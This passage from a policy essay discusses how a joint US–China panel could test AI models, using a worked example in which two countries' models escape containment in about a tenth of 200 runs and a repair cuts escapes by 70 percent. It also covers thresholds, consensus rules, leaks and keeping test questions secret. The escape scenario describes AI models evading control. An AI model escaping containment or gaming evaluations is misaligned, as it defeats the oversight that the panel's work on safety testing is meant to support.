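Without the repair, A escaped 21 times in 200 runs and B 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both delegations had overrated their own country's model and underrated the other's.

The repair reduced escapes by 70 percent, but there were so few escapes that the 95 percent range runs from about 44 to 84 percent. The panel therefore reports that the repair helped, probably by more than half, but did not meet the agreed threshold. Two members publish a note arguing that the threshold was too strict. If the panel had chosen it after seeing the result, the repair's designers would have had a strong reason to argue for an easier one.

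The rules for revision allow a new test with twice as many runs. If the rates stayed the same, the range would narrow to about 53 to 81 percent, and the repair would pass. The panel has to set the number of runs in advance, because a team that decides when to stop by looking at the results can often get the result it wants.

Both delegations also say that their countries' unreleased models behave similarly. The report records this as a claim made to the panel and draws no conclusion from it. Unreleased models may be better at escaping than released ones, so the finding could understate their risk. But any laboratory can repeat the published test on its own unreleased models and improve its safety without telling anyone the result.

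### Loyal delegates, weak reports and leaks

States will send loyal delegates and would probably ignore a panel of disloyal ones. Chan told the Washington discussion that official dialogue matters because it brings Beijing's support. The procedure is meant to limit what a loyal delegate can change. In the example, a delegate under instructions could argue for an easier threshold, submit a dictated estimate or refuse to sign the report, but could not record 12 escapes as 2 while a colleague from the other country was also counting.

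Delegations could keep a good question off the agenda, and no rule prevents that. The panel could publish a list of the questions each delegation declined, though secrecy laws would account for some of the refusals.

A joint report is also likely to include only the weak claims that everyone accepts if every member has a veto. Karl and colleagues define consensus as the support of an overwhelming majority, but on a Chinese–American panel that could let the outsiders and one country outvote the other, whose government would then dismiss the report. It might be better to require a majority within each delegation for an agreed finding, and to print everything else as disputed, with the evidence beside it.

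Choosing thresholds in advance also helps. Members then bargain before anyone knows whom a strict standard will hurt, and they can't easily negotiate the count afterwards. They can still agree on a question whose answer wouldn't matter, and people can accept the same numbers but disagree about what to do. MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding*, a short guide from Susskind's university, acknowledges that using the same results "does not guarantee agreement".

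The danger of leaks is the most serious of these objections. Former officials told Chow that Washington is interested in what safety talks reveal about China, which gives Beijing a good reason to be wary of the talks. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the joint technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. That might suit two countries that had already accepted intrusive inspections, but it would scare participants away from a voluntary inquiry.

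A fact-finding panel should collect as little information as possible. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, shows one way to do this. Bucknall and colleagues write that the treaty limited how much detail the sensors could record and allowed the observed country to inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

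A joint inquiry into AI could run its tests where the model is kept and take away only the results both sides have agreed to share. The testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a laboratory that sees them in advance can train its model on them. A paper by Bucknall, Trager and Michael Osborne, cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argues that outside evaluation of a closed model has to protect the privacy of both the developer and the evaluator.

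Scientists can also reveal secrets in conversation. A scientist's choice of test suggests what worries their laboratory, and visible surprise at a result can reveal what the laboratory has already tried. Working only on released models protects most secrets, but it leaves out unreleased and military systems.
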